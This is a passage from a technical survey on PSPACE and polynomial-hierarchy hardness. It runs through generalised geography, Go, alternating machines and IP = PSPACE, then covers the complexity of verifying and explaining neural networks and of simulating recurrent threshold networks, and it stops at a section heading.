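In the children's game of geography, players take turns naming places. Each name must begin with the last letter of the one before, no name may be repeated, and a player who is stuck loses. *Lecture 14*, from a course at the University of Massachusetts, uses the places Amherst, Texas, Tulsa, Selma and Africa. Suppose the first player opens with Amherst. If the second player answers Tulsa, the first replies Africa and wins, because the only other place beginning with "a" is Amherst, which has already been used. The second player should answer Texas, which forces Selma and then Africa, leaving the first player stuck.

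In generalised geography, the nodes of any directed graph replace the places. A token starts on a given node, the players take turns to move it along an arrow to a node it hasn't visited, and a player who cannot move loses. The problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win. Each move visits a new node, so a game on N nodes lasts fewer than N moves, and a recursive search like the one for TQBF solves the problem in polynomial memory.

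To prove hardness, take the formula from the UMass lecture:

∃a ∀b ∃c [(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ ¬c)]

It is true. The ∃ player sets a to true, waits for b, and gives c the same value as b.

The graph has a diamond for each variable: a top node, a "true" side, a "false" side and a bottom node. Arrows lead from the top to both sides and from both sides to the bottom. The bottom of a's diamond leads to the top of b's, and the bottom of b's to the top of c's. The bottom of c's diamond leads to a connecting node, which has arrows to three clause nodes. Each clause node leads to one node for each of its literals. Each literal node leads back to the matching side of its variable's diamond, so the node for c leads to the true side of c's diamond and the node for ¬b leads to the false side of b's.

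The token starts at the top of a's diamond, and the ∃ player moves first.

| Move | Player | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∃ | Chooses a side of a's diamond |
| 2, 3 | ∀, ∃ | Forced moves to the bottom and on to b's diamond |
| 4 | ∀ | Chooses a side of b's diamond |
| 5, 6 | ∃, ∀ | Forced moves to the bottom and on to c's diamond |
| 7 | ∃ | Chooses a side of c's diamond |
| 8, 9 | ∀, ∃ | Forced moves to the bottom and on to the connecting node |
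| 10 | ∀ | Chooses a clause |
| 11 | ∃ | Chooses a literal in that clause |
| 12 | ∀ | Must move to the side that the literal leads to |

If the chosen literal is true, the token has already visited that literal's side of the diamond, so the ∀ player is stuck and loses. If the literal is false, that side is free and the ∀ player moves there. The only arrow from there leads to the bottom of the diamond, which the token has already visited, so the ∃ player is stuck and loses.

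Suppose the ∀ player makes b true. If the ∃ player makes c true, every clause has a true literal, so the ∃ player can answer any choice at move 10. If the ∃ player makes c false, the ∀ player picks the clause ¬b ∨ c, whose literals are both false, and wins. In general, the ∃ player can win the game on the graph exactly when the formula is true.

The example needs 22 nodes and 30 arrows. For a formula with n variables, m clauses of three literals, and alternating quantifiers that start and end with ∃, the construction uses 4n + 4m + 1 nodes and 5n + 7m arrows. Lichtenstein and Sipser, who credit the theorem to Schaefer, give essentially the same construction, but their formula ends with ∀, so they don't need the connecting node.

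The proof depends on the order of the diamonds. If the ∃ player had to choose c before the ∀ player chose b, the ∀ player could give b the opposite value and then pick the clause that fails. The ∃ player would lose although the formula is true.

A less obvious mistake is to save nodes by merging the bottom of each diamond with the top of the next, which can turn a false formula into a win for the ∃ player. Without the merge, getting from one top to the next takes three moves, and because three is odd, the next choice belongs to the other player. With the merge, it takes two moves, so the ∃ player makes all the choices and the graph encodes SAT. For the false formula ∃a∀b∃c (b), the ∃ player would choose the true side of b's diamond and win.

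### From geography to Go

Geography then became a starting point itself. Lichtenstein and Sipser used it to prove that Go is PSPACE-hard on an n × n board. The arrows in the geography graph cross, but paths on a Go board cannot. They therefore replaced each crossing with a small subgraph that leaves the winner unchanged, then translated the resulting graph into a Go position.

In this position, Black has almost surrounded a huge group of white stones, and whoever wins that group wins the game. White can escape only through a gap, which leads into corridors and junctions laid out like the graph. Black can win exactly when the ∃ player can. At each junction, the proof shows that a player who leaves the intended line of play loses within a few moves.

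Lichtenstein and Sipser claimed only that Go is PSPACE-hard, not that it is PSPACE-complete. They could not prove that every game of Go ends within a polynomial number of moves, so they could not use the argument that puts geography in PSPACE.

The game reading of TQBF also applies to problems that are not games. In *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018) studied honest, perfectly rational agents trying to learn one yes/no fact. Each agent may receive a private signal at the start. At every time step, all agents announce which answer they think more likely and update on what their neighbours announce. The problem is to work out what a given agent should announce next.

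The reduction takes a formula with N variables in K alternating blocks and M clauses. The private signals of certain agents represent an assignment, and small groups of agents check the clauses. A chain of observers, each seeing one fewer block of variables than the one before, enforces the order of the blocks. The last observer becomes almost certain that the signals record a game in which one side followed a winning strategy, and believes "yes" or "no" depending on which side it was. The network has O(N²(N + M)) agents. Unlike in reductions to board games, every check also gives the observer evidence about the yes-or-no fact itself, so the construction needs extra agents to cancel this effect.

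### Machines that alternate

In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer built alternating quantifiers into a model of computation. A nondeterministic machine makes only existential (∃) choices. An alternating machine has existential states, from which at least one possible next step must lead to acceptance, and universal states, from which every possible next step must. Each branching is like a process that starts a copy of itself for every option, waits for the answers, and combines them with "or" in an existential state and "and" in a universal one.

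Such a machine can solve TQBF in polynomial time by branching existentially at each ∃ and universally at each ∀, then evaluating the matrix. Every PSPACE problem reduces to TQBF, so alternating machines can solve all of PSPACE in polynomial time. Conversely, an ordinary machine can explore the branches one after another in polynomial memory. Alternating polynomial time is therefore the same class as PSPACE.

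One can also prove this without TQBF. An alternating machine can run Savitch's recursion directly, guessing each midpoint existentially and branching universally to the two halves of the path. This gives a second proof that TQBF is PSPACE-hard, which appears in UMass' lecture. The machine's choices become quantified variables, such as c₁ with ∃ and c₂ with ∀. Cook's construction then turns the remaining check of those choices, an ordinary polynomial-time computation, into a formula whose extra ∃ variables go at the end of the quantifier list.

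Chandra and colleagues also proved that alternating machines with polynomial memory and no time limit can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. This explains why the length of a game matters. When a game always ends within polynomially many moves, an alternating machine can play it out in polynomial time, so finding the winner is in PSPACE. Without such a limit, finding the winner can be harder, and the paper cites two-player games for which it provably takes exponential time.

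### Convincing a weak checker

A true quantified formula has no known short certificate, but a prover can convince a verifier that it is true through an interactive proof. According to Mittmann (2006), *IP = PSPACE*, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had a method for the whole polynomial hierarchy on 13 December 1989, and Adi Shamir had one for all of PSPACE on 26 December. Shamir's result appeared in a journal as Shamir (1992), *IP = PSPACE*.

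IP stands for "interactive proof". To decide whether a statement is true, a checker with polynomial time and a source of random numbers exchanges messages with a prover, who has unlimited computing power and may lie. The prover must be able to convince the checker if the statement is true, but every prover must fail, except with small probability, if it is false. Since TQBF is PSPACE-complete, a protocol for it gives a protocol for every problem in PSPACE.

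The protocol starts by turning the formula into arithmetic:

| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| ¬x | 1 − x |
| P ∧ Q | P · Q |
| P ∨ Q | 1 − (1 − P)(1 − Q) |
| ∀x P(x) | P(0) · P(1) |
| ∃x P(x) | 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)) |

Both columns give the same answers for inputs 0 and 1. But the polynomials on the right also have values at inputs such as 2 or 37, where the formula is undefined, and the checker can use these extra values to catch false claims. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points, so a false polynomial almost always differs from the true one at a random point. The checker does all arithmetic modulo a prime q to keep the numbers small.

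Each quantifier multiplies two copies of a polynomial, which can double its degree. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, puts the degree as high as 2ⁿ · 3m for n variables and m clauses, too high for the checker to read the polynomial. Since xᵏ = x when x is 0 or 1, the protocol can replace every power of x with x itself without changing any value that matters to the formula. It does this after every quantifier and checks each replacement as a step. Katz credits this version to Shen. UMass' notes on the theorem limit the degree with another normal form, in which no variable has more than one ∀ between its quantifier and any place where it occurs.

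Take the false formula ∃y∀x (x ≠ y), with q = 101. After the powers are replaced, the matrix is x + y − 2xy. The step for ∀x gives y(1 − y) = y − y². Replacing y² by y turns this into 0, and the step for ∃y also gives 0, which means the formula is false. A lying prover claims that the result is 1.

1. The checker asks for the polynomial to which ∃y applies. The true one is 0, which would reveal the lie, so the prover sends a false one, say y. The checker computes 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1, which fits the claim, and then picks a random value, y = 37. The prover now has to defend the value 37, when the true value is 0.
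2. The checker asks for the polynomial before the replacement of powers. The true one, y − y², turns into 0 and does not give 37. The prover sends y² instead, which turns into y and passes. The checker picks a new value, y = 10. The prover now has to defend 100, when the true value is 10 − 100 = −90, which is 11 modulo 101.
3. Three more rounds remove ∀x and the two replacements inside it. The checker then evaluates the matrix's original polynomial without help and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

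The prover escapes detection only if a random value is a point where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. In the first round, the two agree only at y = 0, one of 101 possible values. In general, Katz bounds the chance of escape by (3mn + n²)/q. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the protocol has 5,150 rounds, and with a prime q close to 2⁶¹ the chance is below one in ten trillion.

Every problem that has an interactive proof is in PSPACE, because a prover's best chance of success can be computed in polynomial memory. The algorithm searches the tree of possible conversations, taking the maximum where the prover moves and the average where the checker picks at random. It needs only polynomial memory for the same reason that evaluating a formula does. Shamir's theorem does not make TQBF easier to solve, since the prover still has to compute the polynomials.

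### Other starting points

If the target already stores bits and updates them by fixed rules, directly simulating a machine with polynomial memory is often simpler than reducing from TQBF. The author only needs a way to carry out one step of the machine and repeat it, without encoding players or clauses.

A closely related problem is reachability in a succinctly described graph. The graph is given as a Boolean circuit that takes two n-bit node names and outputs 1 if an arrow leads from the first node to the second. The problem is to decide whether a path leads from a given start to a given goal among the 2ⁿ nodes. The UMass lecture proves this PSPACE-complete by using a machine's configurations as the nodes and a circuit that checks whether one configuration follows from another in a single step. Reachability is a good problem to reduce from when there are moves but no opponent, as in planning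 or checking whether a system can reach a bad state.

Automata are a good starting point for hardness proofs about systems made of many small parts that run in step. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is its current state. In 1977, Dexter Kozen published a proof that deciding whether all the automata in a given list accept some common string is PSPACE-complete. Even if each automaton is small, the number of combined states is the product of their individual numbers of states.

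TQBF is more convenient when the target problem contains opposing interests or nested choices. The same construction also gives hardness results for each fixed number of quantifier alternations. Hązła and colleagues encode one block of quantifiers in every two time steps, so predicting an agent's announcement at time 2K is already hard for the K-th level of the polynomial hierarchy.

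## Feedforward networks: questions with one or two layers of quantifiers, 2017–2025

Computing a feedforward network's output on a given input, layer by layer, takes polynomial time. Questions about the network become hard when they range over all inputs, or over all sets of features or neurons. Their difficulty depends mostly on how often ∃ and ∀ alternate, and the questions people usually ask have only one or two layers of quantifiers. If one of these were PSPACE-hard, PSPACE would be contained in the first or second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which few theorists expect.

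### Verification: one ∃ over inputs

The verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Guy Katz and colleagues claimed this in 2017, but their proofs of membership in NP and NP-hardness both had gaps. Sälzer and Lange first published a complete proof in 2021, and it also appears in their 2022 paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz's team used the bad input as the certificate, which can be checked by running the network and looking at the output. But a certificate must have polynomial length, and the inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange use a shorter certificate, a guess for each ReLU unit of whether it is active (passes its input on) or inactive (outputs 0). With these guesses fixed, the network has no ReLUs left and computes a linear function.

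Take Bollig's faulty network for the larger of two numbers, which has three ReLU units. Does any input with both numbers between 0 and 100 give an output of at least 105? Guess that the first and third units are active and the second is inactive. The network then computes 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07, and the input has to meet these conditions:

- 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂ ≥ 0 and 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂ ≥ 0, so that the first and third units are active
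- −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂ ≤ 0, so that the second is inactive
- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 100 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 100
- 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07 ≥ 105

A list of linear conditions like this is a linear program, and polynomial-time methods can find a solution or show that none exists. Here (100, 0) is a solution, with an output of 107.9. The certificate was three bits long, one per unit. The argument also fills the gap in the original proof, because if a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial length. So if a bad input exists, a short one does too.

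Three ReLU units have eight possible on/off patterns, and k units have 2ᵏ. If k is fixed, trying them all takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units, not from the real numbers.

Deciding whether a network has a bad input is NP-complete, so deciding whether it is safe, meaning that it has no bad input, is coNP-complete. One bad input proves a network unsafe, but no known type of certificate gives a short proof of safety for every safe network.

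### Building a formula out of ReLUs

The hardness proof turns a 3-CNF formula into a network that has an acceptable input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The gadgets below follow Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, except for the last one, which corrects a printed formula that repeats a term and gives the wrong value at x = 0.

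| Part of the formula | Gadget | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Literal x | ReLU(x) | x |
| Literal ¬x | ReLU(1 − x) | 1 − x |
| Clause whose literals add up to s | ReLU(ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)) | s, but at most 1 |
| Conjunction of m clauses whose values add up to t | ReLU(t − (m − 1)) | 1 if every clause has value 1 |
| Test that x is 0 or 1 | ReLU(½ − ReLU(½ − x) − ReLU(x − ½)) | 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, positive in between |

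The input condition is that every variable lies between 0 and 1. The output condition is that the conjunction gives 1 and every test gives 0. For (x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ w), three inputs come out like this:

| x, y, z, w | First clause | Second clause | Conjunction | Tests | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all 0 | yes |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | all 0 | no |
| ½, ½, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ for x and y | no |

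The last row shows why the tests are necessary. The formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) is unsatisfiable because each clause rules out one of the four assignments. But at x = y = ½ the literals in every clause add up to 1, so all four clause gadgets output 1 and the network would accept this input without the tests.

The gap in the 2017 hardness proof was in this test. As Sälzer and Lange describe it, the original gadget computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε, and the output condition requires a result between 0 and ε. The test was meant to accept only values of x close to 0 or 1, but it accepts every x between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = ½, for example, both ReLUs output 0, which satisfies the condition. The unsatisfiable formula above would therefore become a yes-instance.

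Sälzer and Lange then looked for restrictions that would make the problem easy, but found that it remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network uses 2n + m ReLU units. It adds up |xᵢ − ½| over all variables and subtracts ReLU(1 − s) for each clause, where s is the sum of the values of the clause's literals. The problem is then to decide whether the output can equal n/2. Each |xᵢ − ½| is at most ½, and equals ½ only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. The subtracted terms are all 0 only if every clause has a true literal. The output can therefore equal n/2 only at a satisfying assignment.

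For any positive rational numbers c and d, the problem is NP-hard even for networks whose weights and biases all come from the three values −c, 0 and d. Rounding the weights to a fixed number of bits also leaves the problem NP-complete, as long as the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear.

### Sufficient reasons: ∃ followed by ∀

Suppose a network rejects a loan application and the applicant asks why. One kind of answer is a sufficient reason, which is a list of features whose current values guarantee rejection whatever the other features are. The list of all features is always a sufficient reason, so people want a short one. The question is whether there is a set S of at most k features such that, for all values of the other features, the decision stays the same.

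This has the form ∃S∀z. In the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₂ᵖ is the class for questions that start with ∃, and Π₂ᵖ is the class for those that start with ∀. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues compared feedforward networks with perceptrons and decision trees. A perceptron is a single threshold neuron. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch to a decision.

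| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | in P | in P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | in P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

In the first row, S is given, so only the ∀ remains, and the question is coNP-complete for a network. For a decision tree, it can be answered in polynomial time by deleting every branch that contradicts the fixed features and checking whether the remaining leaves agree. The second question is NP-complete for trees because of the ∃ alone, since the ∀ can be checked in polynomial time.

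For a perceptron, even finding S is easy. Suppose the weights are 3, 2, 2 and 1, the threshold is 5, and all four features are 1. In the worst case every feature outside S drops to 0, so S is sufficient if its weights add up to at least 5. It is always best to choose the heaviest features first. The heaviest has a weight of only 3, but adding the next brings the total to 5, so the shortest sufficient reason has two features. The features of a feedforward network can't be ranked this way, because a feature's importance can depend on the values of the others.

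The Σ₂ᵖ-hardness proof is a reduction from Shortest Implicant Core. An implicant of a logical formula is a set of literals that makes the formula true whatever the values of the other variables, so it is very close to a sufficient reason. Shortest Implicant Core is the problem of deciding whether a given implicant has a small subset that is also an implicant.

A list without superfluous entries is not always the shortest list. If the decision is a ∨ (b ∧ c) and all three features equal 1, neither b nor c can be dropped from {b, c}, but {a} is shorter. One can find a list without superfluous entries by starting with all the features and trying to remove each in turn, keeping it if the rest would no longer be sufficient. With n features this takes n checks, each a coNP question. This method may end at {b, c}, and finding the shortest list also requires a search over sets.

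In the worst case, it is easier to determine whether a small set of features could change a decision than whether a small set settled it. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, call a set of features contrastive if changing their values can change the decision. A contrastive set of at most d features exists if there is a set S of at most d features and there are new values for S that change the output. Two ∃s in a row count as one layer, so for networks with true/false inputs the question is in NP, with the altered input as its certificate.

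### Circuits inside a network

Interpretability researchers also look for explanations inside the network. Many work on the hypothesis that a network carries out each task with a small group of neurons, called a circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, expressed the common ways of looking for circuits as formal problems and classified their complexity. Each problem has a local version, about one given input, and a global version, about all inputs.

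| Is there a set of at most u neurons that … | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| reproduces the network's output when the others are gone? (sufficient circuit) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| changes the output when one removes it? (ablation) | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| changes the output when one fixes its activity at a given value? (clamping) | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| brings about the output for another input y when one copies in its activity from a run on y? (patching) | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |

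The local versions are in NP because anyone can check a proposed set by running the network with and without the change. In the global versions, the set must work for every input, which adds a ∀. In local patching, the patched network must give the right output for every input in a given list, but this does not add a layer of quantifiers because the list is part of the instance and a program can go through it.

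The exact complexity of the global versions of ablation, clamping and patching is open. The proofs show that they lie between NP-hard and Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The same bounds apply to necessary circuits, which are sets of at most k neurons that share a member with every sufficient circuit. The local version of this problem again has the form ∃∀. The global version seems to need a third layer of quantifiers (some set, every circuit, some input on which the circuit fails), so counting layers alone does not show that it is in Σ₂ᵖ. Local robustness asks whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given group. It has a single ∀ and is coNP-complete.

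Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the gap between local and global sufficiency partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the inputs that researchers tried but not on others. This may be because checking a circuit on one input takes only two runs, while checking it on all inputs is a problem with a ∀ over inputs. But testing too few inputs can mislead a researcher regardless of how hard it is to check them all.

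Even a search restricted to very small circuits can be large. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 8 trillion sets of five. For a fixed size u, trying every set takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with u. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture, no algorithm for sufficient circuits avoids this growth in the exponent, even if the network's depth, weights and numbers of inputs and outputs are also small. They also rule out several kinds of approximation.

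Some more modest questions can be answered in polynomial time:

- A quasi-minimal sufficient circuit reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one known neuron whose removal changes it. One way to find such a circuit is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The result may be far from the smallest circuit, and some of its other neurons may be superfluous.
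- A similar relaxation works for patching.
- Gnostic neurons, also known as "grandmother neurons", respond to one concept and not to others. Given a list of inputs with the concept, a list without it and a threshold, the task is to find at least k neurons that reach the threshold on every input in the first list and on none in the second. A program runs the network on both lists and examines each neuron separately, so it never has to search through sets.

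One can translate a local circuit question into a SAT instance of polynomial length and solve it with a SAT solver, but no such translation exists for global sufficient circuits unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ.

### Networks that solve SAT: ∀ followed by ∃

The two layers can also come in the other order. Networks trained to solve NP-complete problems are unlikely to be right every time, but for some uses it would be enough if they erred in only one direction. A network for 3-SAT is sound if it never accepts an unsatisfiable formula, although it may reject some satisfiable ones. Sirri (2025) proves in *Computational Complexity of Soundness Verification for Neural Networks* that checking soundness is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and conjectures that the same is true for other NP-complete problems.

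Soundness means that for every formula ψ the network accepts, there is an assignment that satisfies ψ. This condition has the form ∀∃, so deciding soundness is in Π₂ᵖ.

Hardness follows by a reduction from deciding whether a quantified formula ∀u∃v φ(u, v) is true, where u and v are blocks of variables and φ is in 3-CNF. The reduction builds a network that accepts exactly the formulas made of φ and one extra clause per u variable, which fixes that variable as true or false. To do this, the network only has to compare its input with a pattern. It is sound exactly when φ remains satisfiable for every choice of u, which is what the quantified formula states. If φ is (u ∨ v) ∧ (¬u ∨ ¬v), the network accepts φ ∧ u and φ ∧ ¬u, which are both satisfiable, so it is sound. If φ is the single clause u, the network accepts the unsatisfiable formula u ∧ ¬u, so it is unsound. Because this network is built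 by hand and is not a useful SAT solver, the argument leaves open how hard it is to check a trained network.

The opposite guarantee, that the network never rejects a satisfiable formula, needs only one layer of quantifiers. For every formula and every assignment, if the assignment satisfies the formula, the network must accept the formula. This is a coNP question because a counterexample consists of a rejected formula and an assignment that satisfies it, and both the rejection and the assignment are easy to check. A counterexample to soundness is an accepted formula that is unsatisfiable, and there may be no short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

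### Languages with any number of alternations

In each of these questions the arrangement of quantifiers is fixed. A language in which users write their own questions has no such limit. Barceló, Pérez and Subercaseaux, in *Foundations of Languages for Interpretability and Bias Detection*, propose first-order logic for this purpose. Its variables stand for partial inputs, in which each feature is 0, 1 or undefined (⊥). Positive(x) means that x is a complete input that the model classifies as positive, and x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x wherever x is defined. In their loan example, the fifth feature records whether the applicant has children and the sixth whether the applicant is married. To ask whether the model ever lends to a married person without children, one writes

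∃x [Positive(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x]

The problem is to decide whether a given query is true of a given model. Barceló and colleagues prove the following:

- If the query is part of the instance, the problem is in PSPACE for every model whose output one can compute in polynomial memory. The algorithm is the recursive one for TQBF, with partial inputs in place of single bits.
- The problem is PSPACE-hard for perceptrons, even if the length of the query is at most proportional to the size of the model. The same holds for free binary decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees.
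- For feedforward networks, it is already NP-hard and coNP-hard for queries of constant length with one quantifier. With ∃ such a query can express SAT, and with ∀ it can express tautology.

The second result comes from a reduction from TQBF that is almost embarrassingly simple. The model is a perceptron that outputs its first feature and ignores the rest. The reduction keeps the quantifiers of the formula and replaces each variable x in the matrix with Positive(x). So ∀x∃y (x ≠ y) becomes

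∀x∃y [Positive(x) ↔ ¬Positive(y)]

Some inputs are positive and others are not, so each Positive(x) can be true or false, like a Boolean variable. The query is true of the perceptron exactly when the original formula is true.

The difficulty therefore comes entirely from the query. A perceptron that copies its first feature is easy to understand, yet some questions about it are as hard as TQBF. The theorem is about the query language and is not evidence that networks are opaque.

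If the query is fixed and only the model varies, a query with k alternating blocks of quantifiers gives a problem in the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy, provided that the model's output can be computed in polynomial time. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every k there is a fixed query that is Σₖᵖ-hard to evaluate, even on decision trees. A fixed query can be this hard because a single variable that stands for a partial input with n features can encode a whole block of Boolean variables. Barceló and colleagues remark in passing that every fixed query can easily be placed in the Boolean hierarchy, which contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with a fixed number of SAT questions. This is very probably wrong, because given the hardness result it would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse.

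The hard queries belong to FOIL, a language that *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) builds from the same two basic statements. Yet no FOIL query can define something as simple as the shortest sufficient reason, even for decision trees.

ExplAIner, the language in the 2026 paper, restricts how users can combine quantifiers and adds a way to compare the number of defined features in two partial inputs. It can express shortest sufficient reasons, and each of its queries is in the Boolean hierarchy. This complexity bound holds only for models, such as decision trees, where one can check in polynomial time whether all completions of a partial input get the same classification. For feedforward networks, this check is as hard as the first question about sufficient reasons, so the bound does not extend to them.

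Barceló and colleagues also suggest a use for the theorem that IP = PSPACE. A company with large computers could answer a citizen's query about its model and then give an interactive proof of the answer. The citizen could check the proof on a small machine and would not need to trust the company.

### How far counting alternations goes

As a rule of thumb, a question with a fixed number of quantifier alternations is in some level of the polynomial hierarchy, while one with an unbounded number is in PSPACE. These classes are only upper bounds on difficulty, and a question can be much easier than its bound.

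In a neural additive model, each feature has its own small network, and the model adds up their outputs. If each feature has only a few possible values, running its network on all of them gives the most and the least it can contribute, so the method for perceptrons also works here. Bassan and colleagues show that finding a shortest sufficient reason, a question with two layers of quantifiers that is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ordinary networks, is in P for these models. But deciding whether a given feature is redundant, meaning that it never affects the decision, is coNP-complete for the same models, even though this question has only one layer, a ∀. It is hard because the feature matters only if the other contributions can add up to a total close to the threshold, and checking whether they can is a version of the subset-sum problem.

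For some models, evaluating a fixed FOIL query takes polynomial time no matter how many quantifier alternations the query has. Arenas and colleagues found such a class in 2021 among ordered binary decision diagrams, which test features in a fixed order. In this class, every path tests every feature, and the number of nodes per feature stays below a constant.

The rule also depends on two conditions. First, the quantified objects must have polynomial length, which required a separate proof for ReLU networks with real inputs. Second, once all of these objects have values, the remaining check must take polynomial time. It does for a feedforward network, because the computation ends after the last layer, but it may not for a recurrent network.

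## Recurrent threshold networks: whether a neuron ever fires, from the 1980s to 2020

Each step of a recurrent threshold network is easy to compute, but a network of n neurons may go through a large share of its 2ⁿ on/off patterns before a given neuron first fires.

### Networks that settle and networks that don't

Early researchers asked whether a network settles, meaning that it reaches a pattern that no further update changes. The answer was known for symmetric networks, also called Hopfield networks, in which the connection from neuron i to neuron j has the same weight as the one from j to i. Šíma (2008), in *Computational Resources in Neural Network Models*, credits Hopfield with proving in 1982 that if the neurons update one at a time, a number called the energy falls with every change of the pattern. There are finitely many patterns, so the energy can't fall for ever and the network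 must settle. If all the neurons update at once, a symmetric network either settles or ends up alternating between two patterns.

Asymmetric networks need not settle into one pattern or alternate between two. Suppose that at each step neuron A copies neuron B, and B does the opposite of A. If both start off, the network repeats a cycle of four patterns forever: both off, only B on, both on, and only A on.

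*Stability and looping in connectionist models with asymmetric weights* (*Biological Cybernetics*, 1989) showed that deciding whether an asymmetric network "totally stabilizes" is NP-hard and in PSPACE, which left a wide gap between these bounds. Šíma lists a 1987 proof by Alon that deciding whether a network has any stable pattern is NP-complete. The pattern itself is the certificate, and running the network for one tick checks it. But a network may have a stable pattern and never reach it. Šíma credits Patrik Floréen and Pekka Orponen, who surveyed the field in *Complexity Issues in Discrete Hopfield Networks* (1994), with the theorem that deciding whether a network comes to rest from a given input is PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows a general way to answer that question without following the run.

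Symmetric networks can be slow as well. In 1989 Haken found one that works as a binary counter and makes on the order of 2^(s/8) updates before it settles, where s is the number of neurons. Such slow networks need enormous weights, because the number of updates before a symmetric network settles is at most proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A symmetric network with small weights therefore settles in polynomial time. Asymmetric networks have no such bound, and a hardness proof from 2020 needs only very small weights.

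### Does the output neuron ever fire?

Vidya Sagar Sharma and Piyush Srivastava gave that proof in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*. They call the problem Neural-Circuit-Simulation. An instance is a threshold network with an input neuron, which receives no connections, and an output neuron, which sends none. Only the input neuron is on at tick 0, and it stays off from tick 1. The problem is to decide whether the output neuron ever fires.

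Membership in PSPACE is easy to prove. A program can simulate a network of N neurons for 2ᴺ + 1 ticks and answer "yes" if the output fires. If it hasn't fired by then, the network has repeated a pattern and will go round the same loop forever. The program stores the current and next patterns, each with one bit per neuron, and a tick counter of N + 1 bits. For 1,000 neurons, that is about 3,000 bits, although the simulation may need more than 10³⁰⁰ ticks.

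Sharma and Srivastava prove hardness by reducing from TQBF. Their network recursively evaluates a quantified formula. It goes through all 2ⁿ assignments in order, tests the matrix on each, and keeps one bit for every ∀ variable. One could also prove hardness by building a network that directly imitates a machine with polynomial memory, using a small group of neurons for each tape cell.

They number the variables backwards, so that xₙ is the outermost:

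∃xₙ ∀xₙ₋₁ … ∃x₃ ∀x₂ ∃x₁ φ(x₁, …, xₙ)

The quantifiers alternate and n is odd, so the ∃ variables have odd indices and the ∀ variables have even ones. The matrix φ is in 3-CNF, and each variable occurs in it at most four times. The padding and copying techniques from earlier reductions bring any formula into this form. Sharma and Srivastava also require φ to be false when all variables are 0, so that nothing happens while the network is warming up. Adding a clause of three new ∃ variables ensures this.

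### A counter made of neurons

If the binary number xₙ…x₂x₁ increases by one at every tick, x₁ changes at every tick, x₂ at every second tick, x₃ at every fourth, and xᵢ once every 2ⁱ⁻¹ ticks. The outermost variable, xₙ, changes most slowly, as in the recursive algorithm.

The first bit consists of two neurons that copy each other. The input neuron switches one of them on at the start, and the pulse then goes back and forth between them. The second bit is a loop of two neurons with one negation.

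A higher bit has to flip when all the bits below it are 1, which is the carry of binary addition. Its new value is 1 if exactly one of the carry and its old value is 1, which is the exclusive-or function. No single threshold neuron can compute this function. Its threshold would have to be above 0, so that it stays off when both signals are off, and each signal alone would have to reach that threshold. Both signals together would then reach it too, although the neuron should stay off in that case. The counter therefore uses two neurons, one for "carry on, bit off" and one for "carry off, bit on", and a third, the bit itself, which fires if either of them did.

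This loop takes two ticks to go round, so the carry signal has to last for two ticks. The loop also makes each bit from the third on come out two ticks later than the one below it. Chains of neurons that only copy their predecessor delay the bits so that they all line up. After a warm-up of 2n ticks, n neurons count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, one number per tick, and then start again from 0. With three variables, the counter shows 1 at tick 7 and 7 at tick 13.

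### Testing the matrix and remembering the answer

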